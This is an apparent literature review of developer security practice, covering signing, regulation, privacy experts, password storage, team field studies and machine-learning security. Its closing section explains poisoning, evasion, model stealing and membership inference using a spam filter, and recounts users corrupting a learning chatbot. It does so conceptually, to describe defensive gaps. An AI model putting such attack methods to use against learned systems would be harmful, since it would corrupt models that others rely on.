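Kalu, Singla and colleagues (2024), in *An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security*, interviewed 18 security practitioners at 13 organisations. All 18 said their teams signed their final products. Ten called signing a strong guarantee of where software came from, but only three reported verifying the signatures on code from their own colleagues. None of the ten verified signatures on code from outside contributors. An engineer whose teammates all signed their code said that if one of them stopped, "I don't think much would really happen."

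The researchers asked interviewees what had changed after a security failure. The 18 failures they described included unexploited flaws, accidents and four deliberate attacks. Teams usually fixed the immediate problem and carried on as before. Six failures led to wider changes in security, and one attack led to a complete overhaul, but only one failure changed how a team used signing. That team was working on a safety-critical product and had found a vulnerability. It adopted a tool that produces signed records of the steps in making the software, so that others can check whether the team followed those steps.

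Kalu and colleagues concluded that regulations and standards had "no direct impact" on software signing but encouraged other measures, such as software bills of materials (SBOMs). Nine interviewees from five organisations said that rules had influenced their security measures, but only two of them connected this with signing.

That conclusion is probably too strong. Four interviewees described signing mainly as a way to meet requirements. One said that software platforms would otherwise have blocked the company's products, which is strong pressure even though it comes from another business rather than a government. Another said that a senior executive had to vouch for the company's software and could be sued personally if the statement was wrong, which made signing "a very high priority".

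Most of the interviewees worked on security products or in security teams, and all of their teams already signed their releases, so neither a new rule nor an incident could have done much to increase adoption among them. Signing is rare elsewhere; an earlier study that Kalu and colleagues cite found signed releases for at most 0.5% of the packages in npm and PyPI. Companies that signed nothing until a regulator or customer demanded it would provide better evidence of the effect of rules.

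### What gets executives' attention

One chapter of Ryan's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Secure Coding in Organisations*, looks at the people who decide how much time and money developers can spend on security. She interviewed 21 professionals, most of them developers, along with three senior managers and two management consultants. When she asked what would push software security up executives' agenda, one interviewee answered "Money. Or Jail Time.", which became the chapter's title.

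These interviewees said that features came first unless management gave a clear instruction. Several named lack of time as the main obstacle to writing secure code. A vice president described a company releasing its code on schedule "come hell or high water" and then formally accepting the risk. Other executives assumed that their software was secure. One interviewee compared this to people planning an office building, who discuss desks and daylight but assume there will be toilets.

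Many interviewees thought that laws and standards made executives more likely to pay for security. A manager who assessed companies for takeover said that regulation was a big reason for the really good security governance he had seen. He pointed to the GDPR in particular, because its fines can rise with a company's worldwide revenue. Another interviewee thought that breaches still cost companies too little. He compared insecure software to warehouses without fire escapes, which owners stopped building once insurance made it cheaper to include one.

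Customers can exert the same pressure. A security manager in Ryan's study put customers' expectations first among his company's reasons for caring about software security, ahead of the law and the company's reputation. Small firms that supply larger ones have to show that their products are secure. Asadi, Biering and colleagues (2025) interviewed practitioners at 15 such firms in Denmark for *No Silver Bullet* and found five ways of doing this, including certificates, questionnaires and meetings with the client. Earlier research they cite found that certificates are often too expensive and complicated for small firms. Customers who use questionnaires also reward good answers, which may not describe a secure product.

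Security incidents seem to have an uneven effect. Ryan's interviewees whose companies had suffered a breach, such as a ransomware attack, said it led to more effort on cybersecurity in general rather than on writing secure code. This resembles the quick repairs in the signing study. A breach at another company could prompt more curiosity. One developer had been trying for some time to get his managing director to take security seriously when, after such a breach, the director came to his desk and asked, "Could that happen to us?"

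Most of these interviewees were describing executives senior to them. Ryan acknowledges that developers rarely hear what a board discusses, and several of her questions required people to predict what would motivate someone else. The senior managers and consultants were better placed to know, but there were only five of them. The interviews are stronger evidence of what happened on the developers' own teams.

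Some of those accounts show how a company can comply with a rule and still defeat its purpose. One company took careful, audited precautions to keep customers' identities separate from sensitive data. But at top management's request, staff also kept the same information in a secret spreadsheet on the company network so that secretaries could process it more easily. An auditor who examined only the official system would have recorded the measure as adopted.

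Fines are also a weaker deterrent for a company that may not survive. The takeover manager said that when a business was failing, it cut training and research, then security soon after, and even its fear of regulators began to fade. Customers of such a company may face more risk just as its rules become less effective.

Regulation could still help developers who wanted to do better. One said a compliance requirement gave them a good argument when asking management for resources. But a company may adopt tools to meet a requirement without having anyone who can explain them. A lead engineer at a company with detailed security processes said automatic checks were flooding teams with support tickets, and that without a security team behind the checks, six or seven people had to "become experts in everything". Another developer had a better experience with a compulsory code audit. The auditor,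 a security enthusiast, willingly answered questions and taught the developer how to store users' passwords properly.

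## An experiment that put a privacy expert on call

In the survey of Android developers, those with expert support reported far more security checks than others, but the survey could not show whether the experts were the reason. Horstmann, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Sorry for bugging you so much*, ran an experiment on the same question for privacy. In a laboratory in Germany, they gave 30 professional developers up to five hours each to work on an app that patients use to book doctors' appointments and store health records.

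The researchers randomly assigned ten developers to each of three groups. The control group's instructions did not mention privacy. The prompted group's instructions told developers to comply with privacy regulations and protect users' data. The expert group received the same prompt and could also send chat messages to a certified data protection officer, who was one of the researchers. Everyone gave a short interview afterwards and received €315.

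### Deleting a patient's account

The developers' first task, repairing the app's backup system, raised no privacy issue, but the next three did. In one, a patient had asked for their account to be permanently deleted. Removing the patient's details from the live database was enough for a working solution, but copies remained in the backups, which the developers knew about from the repair task. To comply with the GDPR, they had to delete or anonymise the data there too.

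Of the 30 developers, 25 removed the patient's data from the live database, but only three removed it from all the backups. One other developer removed it from a single backup. In the interviews, ten developers said that the backup data also had to be removed, but only two of them had done so. The interviewers went through each task and asked what compliance required, so some developers may not have thought of the backups until then.

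Another task was to finish a search tool for doctors, which had to show them only their own patients or patients who had given permission. The last was to build a system for emailing advertisements to users, which had to check that each had consented.

### How the groups compared

Of the 90 solutions, 79 were not fully compliant. One departed so far from the instructions that the researchers left it out of the prompted group's total.

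| Group | Fully compliant solutions | Partly compliant solutions | Developers with at least one fully compliant solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 1 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 1 of 10 |
| Prompted | 3 of 29 | 3 of 29 | 3 of 10 |
| Expert | 7 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 5 of 10 |

In the expert group, 23% of solutions were fully compliant, compared with 10% in the prompted group. But it is safer to compare how many developers succeeded at least once, because someone who thinks about privacy in one task is likely to do so in the next. Eight of the 20 developers in these two groups did. If the expert made no difference, dividing the 20 at random would still produce a gap of two or more successful developers about 65% of the time. The larger gap between the expert and control groups would arise by chance about 14% of the time. Horstmann and colleagues presented the study as qualitative and did not claim that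 its results would generalise.

The groups also differed in experience. Four of the ten control participants gave job titles such as student, trainee or apprentice, compared with one in the prompted group. One of the expert group's compliant solutions came from a cyber security engineer who never contacted the expert.

Only four of the ten developers in the expert group wrote to the expert. They produced five compliant solutions out of a possible 12. The six who did not write produced two out of 18, about the same rate as the prompted group. We would expect this if an expert helps only those who ask, but the developers chose whether to ask, and those who did may have cared more about privacy to begin with. One of them had cleaned the backups before telling the expert about it.

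The expert's clearest contribution was probably to the email task. Two developers who had discussed consent with the expert built a consent check, and nobody in the other groups did. Neither finished the email system, although both worked for about five hours. None of the 13 working email systems checked for consent.

Unfinished work also makes the figure of 79 harder to interpret. Only 58 of the 90 solutions worked, so some developers failed to comply because they had not got far enough. Developers did best on the search task, which accounted for six of the 11 compliant solutions. The app already had a system for patients to grant doctors access to their records, and five of the six successful developers reused it. One of them was in the control group and had neither a prompt nor an expert. A component that makes compliance easy may therefore help as much as having someone to ask.

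### What developers asked and why others held back

Developers mostly used the chat to confirm their own ideas. One asked whether patient data also had to be deleted from the backups, then said in the interview that the answer had been "kind of obvious". Another proposed sending the first advertisement to all existing users with a link to opt out of later ones, and asked whether this was acceptable. This developer wrote more than anyone else, and the paper takes its title from their apology for "bugging" the expert.

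Of those who held back, one was "kind of afraid of asking too much", and some did not know what to ask. Another suggested they had been "too lazy" and wanted to finish the tasks. Three said they had not needed help, but only one of them produced a compliant solution. One claimed not to have noticed the privacy prompt or the chat, although the screen recording showed them reading the prompt and using the chat window. Four said that, looking back, they should have asked more.

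Most of the developers seem to have concentrated on making the software work and left privacy for later, or for someone else, and so had little reason to consult a privacy expert. One developer who noticed a problem in the existing code said, "it's already in the project, so it's not my fault." Only four of the 30 developers looked up anything about privacy online, while many searched for technical help. Searching online doesn't bother anyone, so fear of being a nuisance is unlikely to be the main reason developers didn't consult the expert.

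In a later study, *I need to learn better searching tactics for privacy policy laws*, Horstmann, Hong and colleagues (2026) told 30 developers to look for privacy problems in a description of a fitness app. The developers worked from their own knowledge, then used the web and ChatGPT in random order, with ten minutes for each source. They preferred ChatGPT to the web, although they did not fully trust it. Its answers were often generic and missed problems specific to the app, though newer models may do better. An AI assistant removes the embarrassment of asking, but developers still have to think of asking, which the instructions in this study prompted them to do.

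### Privacy experts at work

Developers may also bring habits from their jobs. Horstmann, Domiks and colleagues (2024), in *Those things are written by lawyers, and programmers are reading that*, interviewed ten developers, ten privacy experts and ten team coordinators, such as product owners and project managers. Nineteen of the 20 developers and experts said they often communicated through someone in a leadership position. Experts hired from outside a company commonly wrote a list of requirements and were then unavailable for questions. A developer used to this arrangement has had little practice asking experts questions.

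Six of the experts said developers saw them as an obstacle. One said, "You're always seen as the blocker." A developer who expects to be told "no" or given extra work may prefer not to ask. This would be a rational way to meet a deadline, even if the developer likes the expert and knows the advice would be good.

Experts' answers may also be hard to use. Developers complained of legal language and requirements without concrete steps, and two said that experts lacked technical knowledge. Deleting one person's data from a set of backups is both a legal and a programming problem, so a lawyer may be able to answer only the legal part. Similarly, when a developer in the laboratory accidentally deleted too much backup data and asked the expert what to do, the question fell outside the expert's role.

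Developers also had little reason to fear that anyone would discover a mistake. Half of the experts said there was no process for checking that a team had met their requirements. One said the requirements were "normally just sent out and then that's it".

These interviews offer plausible reasons for the silence in the laboratory but don't establish them, because they involved different people, whom Horstmann and colleagues recruited from 16 countries through a freelancing website. Four of the developers also had the opposite complaint, that they were rarely involved in discussions of privacy requirements, and they wanted someone to contact. Both problems could exist at once, since developers who want an expert may still not consult one when doing so takes time from work their manager is waiting for.

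### When clients ask for secure passwords

Simply asking for security seems to have achieved more in experiments on password storage. In *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019) posed as a start-up that had just lost its developer and hired 43 freelancers to write the registration code for a photo-sharing site. They asked some to store passwords securely and did not mention security to the others. Ryan, Roedig and Stol (2026), in *Software security is your highest priority. Do your developers know that?*, report that the freelancers were more than three times more likely to deliver a secure solution when asked for one.

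That ratio means little without the underlying rates. In the privacy experiment, the prompted group was also about three times as likely as the control group to deliver a compliant solution, but about 90% of its solutions failed. The freelancers succeeded more often. According to *Developers Not Immune to Sloppy Password Practices*, an article in a security vendor's magazine, 17 delivered secure code and 25 did not.

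The password request was easier to satisfy because it specified one measure, for which developers can find ready-made code. The privacy prompt gave only a goal, so developers had to work out what it meant for backups, searches and emails. The researchers in the password experiment, posing as a start-up, also checked the freelancers' work. If the code stored passwords as plain text, they asked for secure storage before accepting it, whereas nobody in the privacy experiment sent a solution back.

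Even a specific request can produce a measure that protects no one. Some freelancers used Base64, a way of rewriting data that anyone can reverse. Others confused encryption, which anyone with the key can undo, with hashing, which is designed to be irreversible and is the standard way to store passwords. If the result looked hashed, Naiakshina and colleagues deliberately asked for no further changes, as a client who knew little about security might do, believing that the request had worked.

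The researchers found no effect of pay on security when they offered some freelancers €100 and others €200, though they thought this needed more study.

### How far the laboratory resembles a workplace

Almost all the freelancers believed they had a real client, but their solutions were of similar quality to those of 40 computer science students in two earlier laboratory studies. This comparison helps test the common objection that people in laboratory studies would take more care if the work were real. None of the 20 students whose instructions left out security stored passwords securely, compared with 12 of the 20 who were asked to. Of the 28 who failed, 15 said they would have done better for a real employer. Some freelancers who had submitted insecure code also said afterwards that they would store passwords securely without being told to.

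Ryan and colleagues object that the password experiments used contrived settings and left out team and organisational factors. "Contrived" is too harsh for the freelancer study, in which people did paid work for what they thought was a company. But the objection about team and organisational factors is fair, since a freelancer has no teammates or manager.

Their own survey suggests that these factors matter. It covered 962 people who wrote code, most of them in organisations, and counted how many of 12 common security activities their workplaces used. Among those in organisations, this count correlated at 0.63 with a score for time, support, communication and the priority given to security, but at only 0.25 with a score for developers' freedom to introduce security tools and raise concerns. As in the Android survey, both measures in each correlation came from the same person's answers. Still,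 no experiment with developers working alone can reproduce these conditions.

The privacy experiment differs from a workplace in ways that could bias its results in either direction. The developers had to learn an unfamiliar app in one sitting, and 14 mentioned technical inexperience. They would probably comply more often in code they knew. No real patients could come to harm, and nobody faced dismissal or a fine. But the expert was available during the session, whereas a developer at work may wait weeks for an answer. Asking a stranger in a laboratory is also less risky for a developer's reputation than asking a senior colleague.

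The researchers chose a laboratory partly so that participants could not get help without the researchers knowing. That made the comparison cleaner, but it also left participants without the colleagues whom developers in Assal and Chiasson's survey relied on most. In a company, a reviewer might have noticed the forgotten backups, or a manager might have agreed to drop the advertising emails. Seven participants said that at work they would raise privacy or security concerns with colleagues or superiors. One said they would have told the chief technology officer that the company could not send the emails as requested.

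Participants' predictions about how they would behave at work need some caution. Six said that in real life they would contact an expert or a legal team, but two of them had an expert available in the experiment and never wrote to that expert. Ten said they would probably behave at work much as they had in the laboratory.

The experiment is therefore better evidence about a chat service that developers can ignore than about in-house expertise in general. Horstmann and colleagues suggest testing whether developers would ask more often if they had a rapport with the expert. An expert who sits with the team might also notice the backups without being asked.

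## Field studies of security experts working with development teams

Three field studies took place in settings closer to an ordinary workplace than that of the privacy experiment. In one, outside consultants tested a group's product, trained its developers and left. In another, the expert was a permanent member of the team. In the third, developers at two companies dealt with many security problems themselves or with a colleague's help.

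Most of these developers used a version of Scrum, in which a team takes tasks from a ranked list, the backlog, and completes them in short periods called sprints. Each task has a written record, or ticket. If a security fix has no ticket, or its ticket ranks below those for new features, the team may never get to it, even if every developer thinks it matters.

### Consultants who tested the product and left

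*Can security become a routine?* (Poller, Kocksch and colleagues, 2017) reports a study that followed a development group during and after a visit from security consultants. An earlier paper, *Penetration Tests a Turning Point in Security Practices?* (Türpe, Kocksch and Poller, 2016), appears to describe the same fieldwork. The group had 37 members in seven teams across Asia, Europe and North America, and made a web dashboard that businesses use to analyse their processes. Respondents to a first questionnaire rated their general development skills highly, but most said they knew very little about security.

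The consultants spent two months trying to break into the product and reading its code. They then entered 56 vulnerabilities, 24 of which they rated critical, into the developers' ticket system. A month later, one consultant ran a three-day workshop, which included hacking exercises, for 23 members of the group. The researchers followed the group for a year. They observed the workshop, read tickets and meeting minutes, and interviewed 14 members and the consultant six to ten months after the workshop.

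Before the workshop, the developers had fixed only 4% of the vulnerabilities, and eight of the 12 who answered a questionnaire at that stage had not reviewed the findings. In the two months after the workshop, the group fixed about 77%. Türpe and colleagues could not tell whether the workshop or the release schedule was responsible for the fixes.

Interviewees said the visit had made them more aware of security. But when asked what had changed most in the work process, one answered, "The biggest changes? They were not that big." One of the seven teams had added a few general reminders to a checklist, such as to think about whether a feature might have introduced new vulnerabilities. Poller and colleagues found no other new security practice in the group's records. By their account, the group dealt with the vulnerabilities through its routine for stabilising the product and went on developing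 features as before.

This limits what we can conclude about outcomes from the repairs. A penetration test finds only some of a product's faults. Fixing 56 of them makes the product safer, but developers who write the next feature in the same way will probably introduce similar ones. The researchers did not report a second test, which could have shown whether this happened.

The researchers' explanation focuses on how the company planned its work. Product managers ranked features by expected business value and believed that customers could not see security, so they left it off the list. They thought each team should look after security as a general quality, and that training was enough to make that happen. The developers got no extra time for it and expected no credit. One said that if they did no security work, "nobody would notice". Another wanted managers to make it a formal requirement.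 When the researchers asked who was responsible for the product's security, one interviewee replied, "All of us [are responsible], or not?" Managers and developers could therefore each leave security to the other, and nobody had the job of arguing for it.

This problem did not affect the 56 vulnerabilities, because they came in as defects, which managers already counted. Managers wanted to get the "number down" so they could "argue internally". But a count of open defects falls only when someone repairs a fault, so it does not reflect the faults that developers avoid creating. Türpe and Poller (2017) later argued that bug fixing and quality assurance alone are not enough for security.

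The training may also have been at fault. The consultant explained attacks well but rarely joined discussions about how to solve the problems, and the workshop did not settle who should take on security work afterwards. Better training might have achieved more, even under the same managers. Poller and colleagues also found that members of the group recognised the need for change but defended the planning structure that prevented it.

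The researchers' presence is unlikely to explain this result, because questionnaires and interviews about security would, if anything, have encouraged developers to do more security work.

### An expert inside the team

For *An Analysis of the Role of Situated Learning* (Tuladhar, Lende and colleagues, 2021), a doctoral student in computer science worked as an engineer at a US-headquartered software company three days a week for eight months. His team had five software engineers and several other staff, and looked after two security-related products. About two months before the student arrived, management had told the team to build security into its development process. One engineer had a strong background in security, and management soon gave him the extra task of pushing for improvements.

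For three months, this had no visible effect on the rest of the team. The expert and one colleague worked separately through tickets based on two published security standards. The tickets were not part of the sprint plan, and the other engineers heard about them only in brief updates at the morning meeting. People on the team called this work "burning cycles". The expert complained that he and his colleague were putting in a lot of effort but "nothing is being done about it".

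In the third month, he began a threat assessment, or threat model, for each product. He showed the first one to the team and asked for comments, which started a discussion of how the product's parts communicated. He and the student had also found cases where the product reused secret keys, including one type of installation in which every customer had the same pair of keys.

The expert then suggested a meeting modelled on scrum poker. In scrum poker, team members each estimate how much work a task needs, explain large differences and estimate again until they agree. In the security version, they scored the risk from each fault instead. Two engineers tended to give lower scores than the others in the first meeting. When one of them tried to move on by accepting everyone else's score, the lead engineer objected that team members had to "defend the score or tell us why you changed your mind".

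The value of these discussions is clearest in the case of a private key that the team had left on a public server. Fixing the problem took both the expert's understanding of the danger and the lead engineer's knowledge of the server's history. Other engineers were not worried at first, because the company did not advertise the server to the public. The expert explained how an attacker could misuse the key, and the lead engineer helped him work out why it was there. The team had once used the server to deliver the product to customers, and still used it to set up test systems. Since the tests did not need a public server, they worked with the network engineers to move the setup script to an internal one.

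Tuladhar and colleagues explain the change through situated learning, the theory that people learn a practice by taking part in it with others who already know it. A developer with a problem first gets advice from whoever on the team knows most about it. She applies the advice to her own task, and colleagues question and improve the result in meetings and code reviews. After enough of these discussions, the team settles on a preferred method. The next developer with the same problem asks a colleague, learns the method and can later teach it to someone else.

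The company had already provided online training in secure coding, but engineers struggled to connect it to their own products. Their handling of input validation, which means checking that entered data is safe to process, suggests that working on real faults helped. In an earlier discussion, one engineer had seen little need to validate a form that only administrators could use. After the scoring meetings began, engineers added validation to several parts of the products before the expert requested it, and asked each other where to find code they could copy. One said that validation "doesn't cost much", while admitting that management did not consider it a priority for data that only support staff would enter.

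The researchers believe that the expert's place in the team was decisive for three reasons. He could show how a general security principle applied to the team's own code. His colleagues were more willing to take his advice once they saw giving it as part of his job. He also learned from them, which mattered because he did not know every detail of the products and some of his earlier proposals had not suited them.

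But his presence cannot be the whole explanation, because he had been on the team for more than a year and a half and had reported some of the same faults before without much response. "They were not at all interested in these stuff before", he told the student. This time he had management's backing, an official role, the scoring meetings and working demonstrations of several attacks.

The student, who had a background in security, had also joined the team. He discovered the shared customer keys, helped write the demonstration attacks and rebuilt the way one product checked certificates. Colleagues praised him and the expert together as "pretty good with security". His own work may have caused part of the improvement, possibly a large part in a team of five engineers. Tuladhar and colleagues acknowledge that his age, gender and position shaped what he observed, but they do not include this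 possibility among their limitations.

### Security in ordinary work

In *Security Responses in Software Development*, Lopez, Sharp and colleagues (2023) studied 23 developers at two British companies, none of whom described themselves as security experts. One company made software for managing workforces. The other built systems for clients, and most of its engineers worked at the clients' offices. Larger firms bought both companies in 2016 and brought in specialist security staff and stricter controls.

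The researchers collected data over two and a half years but spent little of that time watching people work. They observed three teams for one two-week sprint at the first company and about 15 people for a day and a half at the second. The rest of the evidence came mainly from interviews, questionnaires and workshops. The evidence therefore shows more about how developers remember and explain their security work than about how often they do it.

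Developers sometimes did work that had security or privacy implications without seeing it as security work. Two developers spent three hours adding logging features to comply with the GDPR and never mentioned security or privacy. In another case, a developer had trouble setting up the keys for secure access to a new system. A more experienced colleague, who was not an expert and could not remember the exact solution, stayed to work through the problem. The developer got the system running and learned something about keys.

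Lopez and colleagues sorted what developers do in such situations into five responses. A developer may follow a colleague's example or a company rule, guide someone else through a problem, explore security out of interest, direct a project's security design, or worry about a problem they see but feel unable to act on.

The same person can respond differently as circumstances change. One developer had eagerly worked through a vulnerability scanner's results at a previous company but, after a promotion left less time for security, said, "I am not looking for these holes or problems." Another had been free to design security into a financial client's system from the start, and had learned cryptography from a teammate. His newer clients preferred existing products and gave him less influence, so he was thinking of doing less to lead security projects. In the DASP framework's terms, both developers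 still had the capability but had lost much of the opportunity.

The researchers concluded that an organisation's position on security may matter more than the efforts of individual enthusiasts. The American study is largely consistent with this. One enthusiast achieved a good deal there, but he had made little progress before management backed him.

### Who can schedule security work

Anyone on the American team could write a ticket, but only the lead engineers could approve it for development. Each week they met with a vice president and the lead sales representative to rank the approved tickets. Customers therefore had someone to represent their requests at the meeting, but the security expert was not a regular member.

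The team created 15 security tickets during the fieldwork, not counting those based on the two standards. The meeting approved eight, and six reached a sprint plan. New customer requests then delayed two of the six. Even the lead engineer, who had said he was excited by the expert's work, proposed adding "some real tickets" after one discussion of security tickets.

Security tickets also took a lot of work, and each sprint had room for only a fixed amount. Engineers often had to trace everything that depended on a risky feature before they could change it. In one case, they had already tried to remove a feature that let an attacker run commands on the system, but customers refused to give it up because they would have had to convert all their existing rules to a new format. One engineer expected a customer to demand that the team fix the fault without removing the feature.

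Unlike the group Poller and colleagues studied, the workforce software company in Britain had a technical product owner responsible for security and privacy. The product owner turned the results of weekly automated tests into tickets, which the team either dealt with at once or added to the backlog. Developers could also ignore the schedule in an emergency. When a tester found that someone could access clients' data through a web browser, the team bypassed its normal process to fix the fault.

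That repair was quick and the danger was obvious. The company's leading security enthusiast found it much harder to win senior managers' support for larger projects, and tried to persuade them with examples from big companies. At the other British company, a specification might require a "highly secure" system, but months could pass before anyone discussed what that meant. In one case, the finished work failed a late security audit.

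These teams could usually make time to fix a fault that somebody had already found. Work that might prevent future faults was harder to schedule because nobody could show what damage it would avoid.

### Code review and asking for help

On the American team, two engineers had to review each change, though usually only one did so thoroughly. If a change was urgent, its author sometimes just described it and asked whether anyone objected. Reviewers mostly compared new code with the team's existing practices, so they were unlikely to notice a security fault that the team made habitually. The expert could catch some of these. In one review, he spotted a possible misuse of a cryptographic library, and the team then discovered that it could also have made the system run out of memory.

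The team treated automatic checks much as XTech's developers did. At management's request, it installed a scanner for outside code with known vulnerabilities. The scanner found problems and blocked engineers from adding new code to the product, so the team switched it off by default and opened a ticket to deal with the vulnerabilities later. Developers at the British company that built systems for clients had tried recording who submitted each change and tracking it through review and release, to guard against malicious insiders. They stopped because it slowed them down.

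Engineers on the American team normally asked each other for help. They posted questions in a group chat and went to whoever knew most about a subject, even if that person was junior to them. One said he would ask a particular network engineer before reading the documentation. Once security became part of daily work, they treated questions about validation code like any others. This may be why they asked so readily, while most laboratory participants with an expert on call never wrote to that expert.

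The developers Poller and colleagues studied had fewer people to ask, and could not name a security expert on their team. The seven teams had only informal contact with each other and fixed their vulnerabilities in different ways. Several developers wanted to know how others had fixed theirs, especially when a fix affected their own code. But this group had 37 people on three continents, while the five American engineers met every morning. Size and distance could explain the difference between the groups as easily as the expert's presence.

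How much colleagues can help one another with security depends on what they know. The British researchers sometimes saw developers support one another while doing clearly insecure things, and suggest that keeping a good working relationship can matter more to developers than behaving securely.

### Security staff as bearers of bad news

The American engineers joked that their expert was "the security police" and that he would not be happy with certain choices. Tuladhar and colleagues present the jokes as a sign of growing awareness, since a developer who expects an objection may avoid the fault. The same expectation could also lead a developer to hide a shortcut. The expert stayed to help fix the problems he reported, which probably made him easier to approach than the privacy experts whom developers considered blockers.

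*Relationship Status* (Naji, Gutfleisch and Naiakshina, 2025) examined relations between developers and security experts in Scrum teams. According to a summary on Chuniversiteit, the two groups often communicated through managers, product owners or other third parties. They rarely spoke directly unless a problem required both kinds of expertise, and security experts found it hard to reach out to developers. If developers hear from security experts only when something has gone wrong, they may come to associate security with trouble.

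The developers enjoyed the consultant's workshop even though he brought bad news, telling them to "trust no one" and dividing people into good and evil. They were willing to listen, but after he left, nobody took over raising the subject of security.

### Colleagues' example

The three field studies cover only four companies, all of which agreed to let researchers in and may have been unusually interested in security. The studies cannot separate the effects of an expert, a supportive manager and a small team that talks every day.

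*Quantifying Developers' Adoption of Security Tools* (Witschey, Zielinska and colleagues, 2015) surveyed developers from 14 companies and five mailing lists about why they did or did not use security tools. It identified 39 predictors of use, the most important of which was seeing peers use the tools. Dark Reading's *What Drives A Developer To Use Security Tools* (2015) also reported that developers were most likely to scan their code if their peers did.

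When a developer runs a security scanner, colleagues can see that it works on the company's code and that using it is acceptable, and they can ask that developer for help with confusing results. Developers may also first hear about the tool from a colleague. Lopez and colleagues cite research by Xiao and others in which nearly half of the participants had learned about security tools from co-workers.

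Visibility could also explain what happened on the American team. While two engineers worked through security tickets separately, the others paid little attention. They became interested when the expert showed everyone the faults and asked for a score.

But the survey result could arise without colleagues influencing each other. If a company makes a scanner compulsory, each developer will use it and see everyone else using it. A team that handles payments may attract several people who would have run a scanner anyway. An experiment could separate these explanations by choosing teams at random and asking one respected member of each to run the scanner where the others can see it.

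## Machine learning teams and attacks on their models

Machine learning teams have to deal with attacks that their colleagues, including the security staff, may never have studied, whereas developers who skip a security scanner could usually find out what it looks for by asking a colleague.

Some spam filters learn from emails that users have marked as spam or legitimate. In a poisoning attack, a spammer could open thousands of accounts, send junk to them and mark it all as legitimate, so that the filter learns to let similar junk through the next time the provider trains it. In evasion, the spammer leaves the training data alone and rewords a message until the filter accepts it. In model stealing, a rival sends the filter huge numbers of emails, records how it classifies them and uses those classifications to train a copy. In membership inference, an attacker studies the filter's outputs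 to work out whether a particular private email was in its training data.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, describe a model as a function f(X, ω), where X is the training emails and ω is the numbers that training adjusts until the output matches the correct labels, Y. Poisoning alters X or Y before training, which changes ω. Evasion leaves ω unchanged and alters a new email after training. Researchers understand defences against poisoning fairly well, but most defences against evasion are in an arms race with new attacks.

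Twitter users once did something close to poisoning a Microsoft chatbot that kept learning from its conversations. They sent it harmful tweets, and within 24 hours it was posting harmful tweets too (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*).

### Why the skill falls between two jobs

The spammer who poisons the filter uses real accounts and presses the same button as everyone else, so a security specialist who looks for malware and stolen passwords may find nothing wrong. The model builder may notice that the filter has become less accurate, but models often get worse for innocent reasons, such as a change in what people write about. The usual remedy is to retrain the model on recent data, which in this case contains the poison. To recognise the attack, someone has to understand how the data shapes the filter and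 suspect that some users are lying.

Even people who know about poisoning can find it hard to identify. One practitioner told Grosse and colleagues about a model that got worse because a single family of malware had become too common in its data. It looked rather like poisoning, but the cause was a badly configured filter.

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, found gaps in what both developers and security staff knew about attacks on their models. The researchers, who worked at Microsoft, interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security at each of 28 organisations, although in some organisations one person did both jobs. Many security analysts assumed that the algorithms in popular toolkits such as TensorFlow and PyTorch were already secure against these attacks. Some organisations that rented models from a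 cloud company expected that company to handle them. One engineer who built models expected attacks but could not tell how badly a system might fail.

Only five of the 28 organisations said they had working knowledge of attacks on models. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. (The paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28, which conflicts with its results.) All 28 said that the security of their AI mattered to the business, but only six were ready to assign staff to it. One analyst, whose main worries were malware and targeted phishing emails, said that attacks on models looked "futuristic". Putting malware and phishing first was defensible for a small security team in 2020. Most of the organisations were in fields such as finance, healthcare and cybersecurity, so the average company was probably even less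 prepared.

Kumar and colleagues wanted to extend to machine learning an approach Microsoft had developed for ordinary software. In 2002, after a worm had exploited a one-line error in its server software, Microsoft stopped developing new software for two months and paired security experts with developers to fix known faults. This work led to a standard set of security practices. According to Kumar and colleagues, reported vulnerabilities then fell by 45% between Windows XP and Windows Vista, and by 91% between two versions of Microsoft's database software. These figures measure outcomes, but they come from Microsoft itself, and comparing two versions cannot separate the effect of the new practices from that of other changes.

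They also called for a shared catalogue of attacks on models, like the one security staff already used for ordinary attacks. MITRE ATLAS is now such a catalogue, so a team today has better material to consult than most of these organisations had.

### Early explanations: awareness and exposure

A year after the Microsoft interviews, Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021) published *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*, an online survey of people who worked with machine learning. (Kakkad and colleagues say it had 72 participants, Grosse and colleagues 83.) Awareness of security and privacy was relatively low. It was higher among people with more years of machine learning work but did not vary with academic education or occupation. This may be because people have more chances to see something go wrong on the job than while studying for a degree. Respondents also seemed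 unsure how to apply the GDPR to their work, another sign that teams can know a law applies to them without knowing what to build to comply with it.

Teams with low awareness of attacks may still have defences. In the 15 interviews for *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), eight interviewees mentioned a measure that protects against attacks on models, but often it was an ordinary part of building a model and they did not connect it with security. For instance, a team that removes odd training examples to improve accuracy may also remove some poisoned ones, yet might report in a survey that it has no security measures. Conversely, nine of the 15 believed that techniques they already used worked as defences, though their belief is not evidence that the techniques did.

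The title of Mink, Kaur and colleagues' *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (2023) reflects a common division of labour. A statistician who sees security as someone else's job has little reason to learn about poisoning, much as developers on ordinary teams leave security work to whoever has the security role. Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 people to find out what kept companies from adopting defences. According to Kakkad and colleagues' summary, a key problem was that practitioners had little exposure to these attacks or the related tools. This barrier is partly organisational, because employers decide which tools to buy and how much working time people can spend learning them.

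*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) states that the security of machine learning systems depends largely on what individual practitioners know, and that they generally know little about security. It cites earlier studies for this, including the 2021 survey by Boenisch and colleagues, so it does not show that awareness was still low in 2025.

### Which organisations had more defences

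Grosse and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners, mostly machine learning engineers, researchers and data scientists, recruited through the researchers' own contacts and online communities. Up to 35 were academics without industry experience. Respondents ticked which of seven approaches their organisation used to secure its AI: documentation, guidelines, mitigations, fail-safe plans, keeping a human in the loop, incident response and security testing. The number of defences is how many of these a respondent ticked.

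This count gives equal weight to very different items. An organisation with a document and some guidelines scores 2, while one that regularly hires people to attack its models, and does nothing else, scores 1. Some items may also have little to do with attackers. For example, a hospital may have a doctor check a model's output because the model makes mistakes.

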